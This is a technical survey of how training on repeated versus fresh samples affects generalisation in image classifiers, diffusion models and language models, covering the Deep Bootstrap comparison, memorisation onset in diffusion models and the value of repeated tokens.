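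## Image classifiers trained on fresh and on reused samples

The calculations for two-layer networks assume Gaussian inputs and a target with a known structure. No comparable theory exists for full-size networks trained on images, but researchers can train one network on reused samples and another on fresh samples, then compare them. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for a wide range of image classifiers in the Deep Bootstrap study. They found that 100 passes over 50,000 images often give nearly the same test performance as one pass over 5 million different images.

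### Two ways to split the test error

A common way to analyse a classifier is to write its test error as the training error plus the generalisation gap. Large networks can fit their training sets exactly, in which case the training error is zero and the test error equals the generalisation gap. Sedghi and Nakkiran (2021), in *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, write that most existing theories of generalisation are vacuous for modern networks and do not predict how well these networks perform.

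The Deep Bootstrap study instead splits the empirical run's test error into the test error of fresh-sample SGD and the gap between the two runs. The first term measures only how fast SGD learns when every image is new. The study's main claim is that the gap is small at every step up to T(n), the step at which the empirical run's training error first falls to 1%. Training beyond T(n) changes the empirical run's test error little, so a network trained to convergence on n images should have about the same test error as fresh-sample SGD stopped at T(n).

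The two splits differ greatly when labels are random. With ten equally common classes, a network that has memorised its training set has zero training error and 90% test error, so its generalisation gap is as large as it can be. Fresh-sample SGD also has 90% test error, so the gap in test error between the two runs is zero.

### The two datasets

Fresh-sample SGD needs far more images than standard datasets contain. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has only 50,000 training images. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore created CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images drawn from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The empirical run makes 100 passes over 50,000 of these images, while the fresh-sample run makes one pass over 5 million, so both process the same number of images.

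The comparison covered convolutional networks, fully connected networks and transformers, with various optimisers and learning rates. It also included 500 random architectures, for which the two runs' soft-errors (one minus the probability given to the correct class) were often within 3% of each other. Architectures that learned faster from fresh images also did better after training on reused ones.

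A second experiment trained the network to tell dogs from birds in photographs from ImageNet, a much larger dataset. The empirical run went through 10,000 images 120 times. The other run had only 155,000 images available, so it went through them nearly eight times to process the same total of 1.2 million. It therefore only approximates fresh-sample SGD, and the experiment tests whether 10,000 heavily reused images do as well as 155,000 lightly reused ones.

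### What makes a classifier generalise

If the claim holds, a design choice can lower the final test error in only two ways. It can make SGD learn faster from fresh images, or it can delay T(n), so that the empirical run follows the fresh-sample curve for longer.

Adding training images works in the second way. Nakkiran and colleagues report that the fresh-sample error falls roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of steps. If T(n) is proportional to n, the final error should fall as n^(−α). For example, with α = 0.3, ten times as many images take ten times as many steps to fit, and the final error halves.

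Data augmentation, which applies random changes such as crops and flips to each image, affects both how fast the model learns from fresh samples and how fast it fits reused ones. In the fresh-sample run, each image is augmented once, which can slow learning if the changes damage the image. In the empirical run, augmentation makes the training set harder to fit and so delays T(n). With α = 0.3, doubling T(n) lowers the final error by about 19%, so an augmentation that doubles T(n) helps if it raises the fresh-sample error by less than about 23%.

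Pretraining, or starting from weights already trained on another task, helps mainly by speeding up learning from fresh images. In the experiments, pretrained networks learned faster from fresh images and generalised correspondingly better when trained on reused ones.

The same explanation applies to network architecture. Nakkiran and colleagues compared two networks from earlier work by Neyshabur. One is convolutional, so each neuron receives input from a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share weights. The other is fully connected and can compute every function that the convolutional network can. Both reach zero training error, but the convolutional network does better on new images. In the Deep Bootstrap account, this is because it learns faster from fresh images, where there is no training set to overfit. Researchers usually attribute the difference to implicit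 bias, a tendency of SGD to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data.

This shifts the question to why some architectures learn faster on some data and why pretraining speeds up learning, both of which Nakkiran and colleagues list as open problems.

### Why the study uses soft-error

The runs would look very different if we compared their test loss. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once a network classifies all the training images correctly, it can keep lowering the training loss by becoming more confident, but it then also becomes more confident about the test images it gets wrong.

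Suppose a network misclassifies 8% of the test images, and its confidence in its answers rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The average test loss rises from 0.38 to 1.11, and would keep growing without limit as confidence increased. The soft-error falls only from 0.088 to 0.080, because no image's soft-error can exceed 1.

Ordinary test error has a different problem when the image does not fully determine the label. Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled 30% of the cats in the CIFAR-10 training set as dogs. After fitting this set exactly, a network labelled about 30% of the cats in the test set as dogs. Fresh-sample SGD would instead learn that every cat has a 70% chance of being labelled "cat". The table compares the two runs, assuming each reaches its limit, on cats whose test labels contain the same noise.

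| On cat images | Fresh-sample run | Empirical run |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70% cat, 30% dog for every image | Certain of cat for 70% of images, certain of dog for 30% |
| Test error | 30% | 42% |
| Soft-error | 42% | 42% |
| Test loss | 0.61 | Grows without limit |

The soft-errors agree because the measure doesn't depend on whether the uncertainty is within each image or spread across images. The classifiers still differ in their most likely class, which is right for every cat in the fresh-sample run and wrong for 30% of cats in the empirical run.

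### Where the agreement ends

Nakkiran and colleagues report that the gap between the runs is larger when the training set is small or when there is no data augmentation. The claim also fails when the soft-error of the empirical run goes up and down during training, as it can near double descent, because the fresh-sample run has no corresponding rise.

The result also depends on stopping when the training error reaches 1%, because after that the empirical run has little left to learn from while the fresh-sample run keeps improving. If the fresh-sample error is 10% at T(n) and falls as t^(−0.3), it will be about 5% after ten times as many steps, while the empirical run would still be near 10%. The study shows that the runs stay close until the network has nearly fitted its training set, but the 1% threshold does not measure when they separate. In the kernel theorem of Ghosh and colleagues,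 for example, the runs can stay close long after interpolation.

T(n), the time the network takes to fit the n images, also comes from the empirical run, so the fresh-sample curve alone is not enough to predict the final test error.

Another concern is that the 5 million images are synthetic. Both runs draw from the same generator, so the comparison is fair, but the gap might be different for photographs. Nakkiran and colleagues checked that the images are realistic by training a wide residual network on 50,000 of them, and it correctly classified 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test images. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) cites evidence that networks learn in very similar ways on CIFAR-5m and CIFAR-10 before any image repeats, but this covers only the first 50,000 images, or 1% of the fresh-sample run. Later fresh-sample experiments also rely mostly on CIFAR-5m,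 so there is still less evidence from photographs.

### Does the noise in the fresh-sample run matter?

The fresh-sample run in the Deep Bootstrap study takes noisy minibatch steps, whereas much of the theory concerns gradient descent on the population risk. Experiments since 2020 suggest that the noise has only a small effect. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) varied the gradient noise by training the same networks with different batch sizes, and compared them after equal numbers of steps. For images, they trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual convolutional network, on CIFAR-5m, and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, on ImageNet.

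With fresh images, less noise was better at any given step. With a fixed set of 50,000 CIFAR-5m images, the curves first followed the fresh-sample curves and then levelled off. Runs with small batches, which have more noise, levelled off at a lower test loss. These runs used no data augmentation, which suggests that the early agreement between fresh and reused images does not depend on it.

The result with fresh images has two possible explanations. Large batches might lead the network to a better solution, or all batch sizes might follow the same path with different amounts of noise. To test this, Vyas and colleagues started a run on CIFAR-5m with batches of 32 and switched to batches of 512 after 1,500 steps. The loss soon dropped to the level of a run that had used large batches from the start.

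They also compared the networks' predictions at equal loss, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. After the switch, the network was about as far from a large-batch network as two large-batch networks were from each other. This was also true when the runs started from the same weights.

They call the shared path the "golden path" and identify it with gradient descent on the population risk. For a quadratic risk with Gaussian gradient noise, they prove that the average SGD weights equal the gradient descent weights and that more noise never lowers the expected risk. Since the run on reused samples follows the run on fresh samples for most of training, they propose gradient descent on the population risk as a noise-free model of ordinary training too.

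The evidence for this proposal is indirect. A batch of 512 images still gives a noisy gradient, so the noise-free path is an extrapolation. The "fresh" ImageNet runs reused images, making ten passes over the data with augmentation. The proposal covers only losses and predictions. The networks' weights differ, partly because neurons can appear in any order. Some regularisation can still help when samples are fresh, since a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even though no image repeated.

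### Why noise helps when images repeat

Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, offer an explanation for the advantage of small batches on a fixed dataset. The bootstrap is a statistical method that resamples a dataset to see how much an estimate varies. A finite sample can create false minima, where the training loss is low but the population risk is high. Gradients tend to differ between examples near such a minimum, so the minibatch gradients vary strongly and push SGD away.

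They test this on functions of two variables. Each training loss is the average of 30 functions drawn with replacement from a set of 30. In one example, the training loss has a false minimum that is deeper and wider than the minimum that generalises well, yet SGD still converges to the better one. Over 100 runs from different starting points, SGD had an average test loss of 5.3, compared with about 11 or more for full-batch gradient descent and for gradient descent with added noise unrelated to the data.

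This fits the results of Vyas and colleagues. These false minima come from the sample, so SGD on fresh samples has none to escape, and its noise brings no benefit. Lan and colleagues also find that explicitly penalising this kind of variability improves the test performance of neural networks.

Noise does not always protect a run from the effects of reusing data. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes a stylised model in which SGD with a large learning rate steadily lowers the test error during the first pass but raises it once examples repeat. A learning rate small enough to be stable over many passes barely improves on predicting zero. The model is not an image classifier, but it shows that the Deep Bootstrap pattern can break down at the second pass when the data and learning rate are unfavourable.

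### What kernels leave unexplained

In 2020, only experiments supported the Deep Bootstrap claim. Ghosh and colleagues have since proved that the effect occurs in a kernel model, where the features are fixed. However, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) show in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that kernels miss an important part of how real networks learn.

One experiment compared a small convolutional network, trained to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, with two kernels. The first is computed from the network's starting weights, and the second is the infinite-width limit of the first. Test error falls roughly as n^(−β) for all three, with the following exponents.

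| Model | β | Reduction in test error from 100 times as many images |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel from the starting weights | 0.185 | 2.3 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 2.7 times |
| Network | 0.307 | 4.1 times |

The network kept its advantage with full-batch gradient descent, without momentum, and with learning rates three times higher or ten times lower. Its kernel kept improving through most of training, whereas the kernel theorem assumes a fixed kernel. A kernel that had first adapted to a fixed number of images still did not match the network's exponent.

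Vyas and colleagues scaled their network so that it would be in the lazy regime at infinite width. With 4,000 training images, the test error first fell as the network widened, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Kernel regression can therefore explain why the empirical and fresh-sample runs might agree, but not how quickly either run learns in a real network. The team found similar results on photographs of house numbers, but does not claim that finite networks outperform kernels on every dataset.

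### Width, label noise and the growth of the gap

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained deep networks with a version of mean-field scaling. With fresh CIFAR-5m images, residual networks of different widths had nearly the same loss and made nearly the same predictions on individual test images throughout training. A width of 128 channels was enough for a network to behave much like an infinitely wide one for the whole pass.

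When the networks instead trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, their training errors differed even at large widths, but their test errors still converged as the width grew. This is consistent with wide networks fitting their training sets differently but learning functions that nearly agree on new images.

The agreement on test images disappeared when the networks trained on 50,000 images with half of the labels noisy. The networks clearly overfitted, their test error showed double descent during training, and networks of different widths performed differently. Some ensembles of narrow networks, which average the outputs of several networks, even did better than ensembles of wider ones. Montanari and Urbani's theory also predicts overfitting late in training when labels are noisy, but these experiments do not test its prediction for when overfitting begins.

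With clean labels, the test losses from training on fresh and reused samples can separate gradually. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, study a linear model on random features, which represents a finite-width network in the lazy regime. When samples are reused, its test loss at first follows the fresh-sample loss, and the effect of reuse builds up over time.

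In their model, the k-th feature has variance k^(−b) and contributes k^(−a) to the variance of the target. For a very wide network, the test loss falls with training time as t^(−(a−1)/b) until it is limited by the number of examples, n. It then levels off at about n^(−(a−1)), provided a − 1 is smaller than 2b. These two expressions are equal at a training time of about n^b, which is an estimate of the departure time. With constants set to one, this is about 430,000 for b = 1.2 and 50,000 images, or nearly nine times n. Label noise makes the departure earlier. In the noisy regression of Lin and colleagues, the exponent is b/a in this notation, which is smaller than b because a is above 1.

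The fresh-sample curves of real networks are less regular than those of the model. Bordelon and colleagues find that the test loss of a residual network on fresh CIFAR-5m images is well described by the sum of a power of the training time and a power of the width. But *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, which extends this kind of theory to networks that learn features, reports that a convolutional network on CIFAR-5m first follows the predicted power law and later improves faster than predicted. A run on reused samples that has levelled off would then fall behind the fresh-sample run faster than the theory predicts.

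## Diffusion and language models trained on repeated data

A classifier that has memorised its training images can still have a low test error, so it is hard to see when it stops following the population run. The departure becomes visible in a diffusion model, the type of model used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion, because the model eventually generates copies of its training images. Training adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

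The loss is the squared error of the estimate, averaged over the training images and the noise. Each step draws new noise, so the network never receives exactly the same input twice. The training images repeat, however, whereas the population run would also use new images at each step.

### Why the exact minimiser copies

The best estimate under squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by how likely each one is. For the population risk, this average covers every image the distribution can produce. For the empirical risk, it covers only the n training images y₁, …, yₙ. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, write out this second average for a noisy input x whose noise has standard deviation σ per pixel:

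estimate(x) = Σᵢ vᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ vᵢ, where vᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

Suppose two training images are a distance of 10 apart and we add noise to the first. With σ = 50, the weights v₁ and v₂ typically differ by about 20%, so the estimate blends the two images. With σ = 0.5, v₁ is about e²⁰⁰ times as large as v₂, so the estimate is essentially the first image. Generation ends at low noise, where the exact minimiser pulls every sample onto its nearest training image. The population minimiser averages over many nearby images that are not in the training set, so it generates new ones.

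Fitting the training set exactly is therefore harmful here, although it was harmless in the junk-features regression. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes the difference to the number of noise draws per image. With a single fixed draw, the task is ordinary regression on n points, where overfitting can be benign, but with many draws the network has to fit many noisy inputs around each image, and overfitting becomes harmful. The paper also cites a proof, valid for any model, that overfitting and good generalisation cannot coexist in diffusion models unless n grows exponentially with the dimension.

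### When good images appear and when copying starts

Diffusion models generate new images in practice because training stops long before it reaches the exact minimiser. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long training takes to get close to it. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in image generation, with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 grey-scale, 32×32-pixel photographs of faces. They used SGD with momentum and batches of at most 512 images.

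At regular intervals, they generated 10,000 images and scored their quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Quality peaked after about 100,000 steps regardless of training set size. Copying began after about 300n steps for a training set of n images. The table shows what follows from these two results.

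| Training images | Good images from about | Copying from about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 100,000 steps | 2.5 million steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

With fewer than about 330 training images, copying would start before the generated images were good. The training and test losses also separate at a time proportional to n. At low noise, the two losses are almost identical at first, then the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises. They separate some time before copies appear, because a small amount of overfitting is not yet enough to make the model reproduce a training image.

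In full-batch training, where each step is one pass over the data, Bonnaire and colleagues find that the number of steps before copying still grows in proportion to n. A larger training set therefore tolerates more repetitions of each image. Training with batches of 512 can't distinguish this from copying that starts after a fixed number of repetitions, because 300n steps then amount to about 150,000 passes over the data for every n above 512.

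Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same linear law and explained it with a kernel argument. At low noise, the empirical minimiser differs from the population minimiser by a narrow bump around each training image. Each bump covers only 1/n of the noisy training inputs, and a kernel method learns a component at a rate proportional to the share of the data that component covers. Fitting the bumps therefore takes time of at least order n, while the time to learn the population part does not depend on n. Ghosh and colleagues showed a similar limit for kernel regression on noisy labels. Favero and colleagues confirmed the linear law in one-hidden-layer networks, including networks that learn features.

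Bonnaire and colleagues obtain the same two time scales in an exactly solvable network with random, frozen first-layer weights and Gaussian data. This network is too small to memorise, however long it trains, once n exceeds the number of random features. When n is smaller, only early stopping prevents memorisation.

### Two models trained on different faces

A second experiment by Favero and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison with the population run. They trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and, at regular intervals, generated images from both, starting from the same random noise. Until the models began copying their training images, they produced nearly identical images. Afterwards the images diverged, and each model's output moved towards its own training set.

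Two models can agree like this only if neither depends much on which faces it saw. They could still share an error that comes from training on only 2,048 faces. Favero and colleagues' experiment with an artificial grammar shows such a shared error. The grammar builds strings through several layers of rules, and they know how many examples a network needs to learn each layer. In one case, each model had 1,024 strings, while learning all the rules takes about 10,000. Two models trained on separate strings computed nearly the same function until they started copying their training data, but they had learned only the shallower rules. The strings they generated obeyed the deepest rules only once the models were copying.

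With enough data, the same kind of model learns the grammar before it starts copying its training strings. For a simpler grammar that takes about 4,096 strings to learn, a model trained on 16,384 made errors in fewer than 15% of its new strings well before it began to repeat its training set. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only by copying them from its training set.

### An exact solution for the lazy regime

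*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) uses a kernel model to calculate the whole course of training in the lazy regime. The number of examples n and the dimension d grow in proportion, and a separate model learns to denoise at each noise level.

Up to training times of order d, the model acts on new inputs as a linear denoiser. As in linear regression, it learns high-variance directions first, and its test risk is lowest at a time of order d. It also fits a separate offset for each training image, over a time of order n. The interval between these two times is therefore wide only if n is much larger than d.

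The offsets eventually make the linear part less accurate on new images. A noisy training input has the form ρx + σz, where x is the clean image, z is the noise to be estimated, and ρ² + σ² = 1. If the offset for a training image cancels ρx exactly, the model can recover the noise by dividing what remains by σ. The linear part therefore drifts towards division by σ, which treats the entire input as noise and no longer uses the covariance the model had learned. No offset cancels ρx for a new image, so the noise estimate is off by ρx/σ.

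This state lasts from times slightly beyond order d up to a fixed higher power of d, while the training loss keeps shrinking and the test risk stays constant. The model reaches the exact minimiser only after a time longer than any power of d. It then subtracts the nearest training image instead of the right one. The two images are nearly perpendicular, so the squared error doubles. For data with variance 1 in every direction, the formulas give the following risks per coordinate.

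| Share of noise in the input's variance | Best denoiser (Gaussian data) | Output of zero | After the training loss vanishes | Exact minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 18 |

At high noise, overfitting costs little, but at low noise the overfitted model is far worse than one that always outputs zero.

Overfitting the loss does not yet make this model copy its training images. As an image forms from pure noise, it stays nearly perpendicular to every training image and never gets close enough to activate the offsets. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for training times up to almost d^(7/6), which includes the onset of overfitting. The samples follow a Gaussian distribution that reflects only the covariance of the data, so this model could not generate a convincing face.

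The theory supports the order of events in the U-Net experiments, but not when copying starts. The U-Nets start copying after a number of steps proportional to n, far sooner than the kernel model does. One plausible reason is that the theory excludes data with low-dimensional structure, which photographs have. Feature learning could also speed up copying.

### Larger models copy sooner

Bonnaire and colleagues also trained U-Nets with half and twice the base width, or about 1 million and 16 million weights. Doubling the width halved both the training time needed to generate good images and the time until the network began copying training images. The ratio between the two times stayed the same, so over this range a larger network did not need more training images to avoid copying, provided training stopped earlier. Favero and colleagues trained a network with about 500 million weights on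 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, some 30,000 weights per image. When they stopped training as the training and validation losses separated, the network had made no copies and reached an FID of 5.4, which indicates good quality.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained networks of 3 to 201 million weights on parts of CIFAR-10. Larger networks memorised sooner but produced better images before memorising. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) extends the linear law to transformers. In its experiments, the time at which copying starts grows as n to a power between 1.0 and 1.1 for both diffusion transformers and GPT models, which predict the next token of a sequence. A larger GPT memorised faster. At equal n, a small diffusion transformer took longer to memorise than a small GPT.

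*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) fits a single law to the transition from memorisation to generalisation across training-set sizes and model capacities. The law predicts the amount of memorisation for combinations of size and capacity not used in the fit.

Pretrained image models can overfit measurably while still generating new images. Kaiser and Kollmann compared the error of several strong models on training and validation images at each noise level. The relative gap grew with training time and model size, shrank with more data, and was largest at intermediate noise. Memorised details matter little at the extremes, because every estimate is close to the average image when the noise is very strong, and the network can nearly return its input when the noise is very weak. After long training, the validation error itself rose.

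Image quality measures can fail to show the departure. Marion and Wu found almost the same FID whether they compared the generated images with training images or with test images, even as the model went from generating new images to copying training images. Both sets come from the same distribution, so copies of the training images also resemble the test images as a set. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the FID also improved, worsened and improved again, which they cannot explain and did not see on ImageNet.

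Marion and Wu consider the absence of copying in large-scale models essentially explained, because the copying time grows with n and soon exceeds any realistic training time. Their explanation is persuasive for the typical image but does not cover every image, since researchers have shown that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E can reproduce some of their training data.

### What a repeated token is worth

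Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. Developers have usually trained the largest ones for about one epoch, so the model trains on most text only once, and training is close to fresh-sample SGD except on passages that occur several times in the data. As the supply of text runs short, developers need to know how much worse it is to train on repeated text than on new text.

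In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of repetition, they compared models of the same size trained on the same total number of tokens. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained with a single pass over 178 billion tokens, and another with four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's validation loss was only 0.5% higher.

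They summarise the results in a formula for effective data. If a model reads U different tokens and then repeats them r times, it does about as well as a model that reads

U + 15U(1 − exp(−r/15))

tokens once. Four epochs (r = 3) are worth about 3.7 fresh ones and 16 epochs about 10.5. No number of epochs is worth more than 16. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that the formula agrees with the Deep Bootstrap account when r is small. It cannot describe runs whose loss rises again, and it underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 epochs.

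Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition instead of inferring it from a formula. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 epochs, using 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. For each model size, they also measured the loss after one epoch on different amounts of text, which shows how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run.

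For example, if two epochs over 100 million tokens give the same loss as one epoch over 190 million, then the 100 million repeated tokens lower the loss as much as 90 million fresh ones would, and each is worth 0.9 of a fresh token on average. The table compares the measured values with the averages implied by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

| Epochs | Formula of Muennighoff and colleagues | Measured, 5 tokens per parameter | Measured, 300 tokens per parameter |
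|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.80 | zero or below | about 0.65 |

The second epoch is nearly as good as fresh text in every case, but the value of later epochs depends heavily on the number of tokens per parameter. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. A value below zero means that the repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single epoch over the same text. This happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs for which Chai and Xiong had a single-epoch run to compare, and the effective-data formula cannot represent it.

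### Why larger models sometimes tolerate fewer epochs

Chai and Xiong also measured the excess loss of each repeated run over a run on fresh text with the same model size and the same number of steps. It depends almost entirely on

z = (number of extra epochs) × (parameters) / (different tokens),

and is about 0.02·z^1.07 bits per byte of text. A model with 1 billion parameters that reads 5 billion tokens four times has z = 0.6, and repetition costs it about 0.01 bits per byte. If it reads 1.25 billion tokens 16 times, the total is the same, but z is 12 and the cost is about 0.29.

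This explains results that seemed to conflict. On a fixed set of 1 billion tokens, a larger model has a larger z. The number of epochs that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion, consistent with larger diffusion models starting to copy earlier in training. When Chai and Xiong instead gave every model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed near four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On computer code, it fell gradually from about 3.1 to 2.5.

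The constants are less certain than the pattern. Chai and Xiong's models are far smaller than leading systems and were trained without weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Weight decay makes repetition less harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues, training on only 100 million tokens, found the lowest loss at 20 to 60 epochs, with models 20 to 60 times larger than the best size for a single epoch. Reaching that loss, which was less than half that of the one-epoch model, took about 7,000 times as much computation.

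### The order and form of the repeats

The harm from repeating data also depends on when the repeats occur. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion tokens the same number of times, but in one version they repeated each slice of the data several times in a row before moving on. This raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset once per epoch. Changing the order of the slices within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. Consecutive repetition also nearly closed the generalisation gap, so the runs with the highest loss on new text had the smallest gap.

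Altering the text at each repetition can help the way data augmentation does for images. Chai and Xiong tried splitting the same words into tokens differently each time. Over four epochs this raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte, but over 16 epochs it lowered the loss by 0.154.

Masked diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, so each pass over a text gives them a different prediction task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared them with ordinary next-token models trained for many epochs on limited text. The diffusion models benefited more from the repeated data and outperformed the next-token models beyond a certain amount of computation.

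The advantage of diffusion language models on repeated data appears to come mainly from hiding tokens rather than from diffusion itself. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to hiding tokens, and reports that next-token models with dropout and weight decay match or beat the diffusion models.

Masked diffusion models still memorise eventually. Favero and colleagues trained one with 165 million parameters on 64 to 1,024 short Wikipedia passages. It began to reproduce the passages after a number of steps proportional to how many there were, and its validation loss rose sharply at the same time.

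### What the final loss leaves out

The language-model comparisons at equal computation measure the gap between runs only at the end of training. The Deep Bootstrap study compared its runs throughout training, which is a stronger test. Two runs with equal final losses could have had different losses earlier, as in grokking, or their losses could be about to separate.

Testing a long run halfway can't fill in the missing moments, because language-model training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end. This reduces the loss, so a half-finished run looks worse than a run planned to stop at that point. Chai and Xiong therefore trained a separate model for each number of epochs, and warn that intermediate checkpoints can rank the options wrongly. Their method suits a developer choosing how long to train, but each point on the curve comes from a different run.

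Favero and colleagues showed that two diffusion models agreed image by image, but two language models can have the same average loss over a large body of text and still give different next-token probabilities.

Small differences in loss can also correspond to much larger differences in the amount of data. Suppose that a fifth of a model's loss depends on the amount of text, and that this part is proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.3. A 0.5% rise in the total loss is then a 2.5% rise in that part, equivalent to losing about 8% of the tokens. If only a twentieth of the loss depends on the amount of text, the same 0.5% rise is equivalent to losing about 27%.
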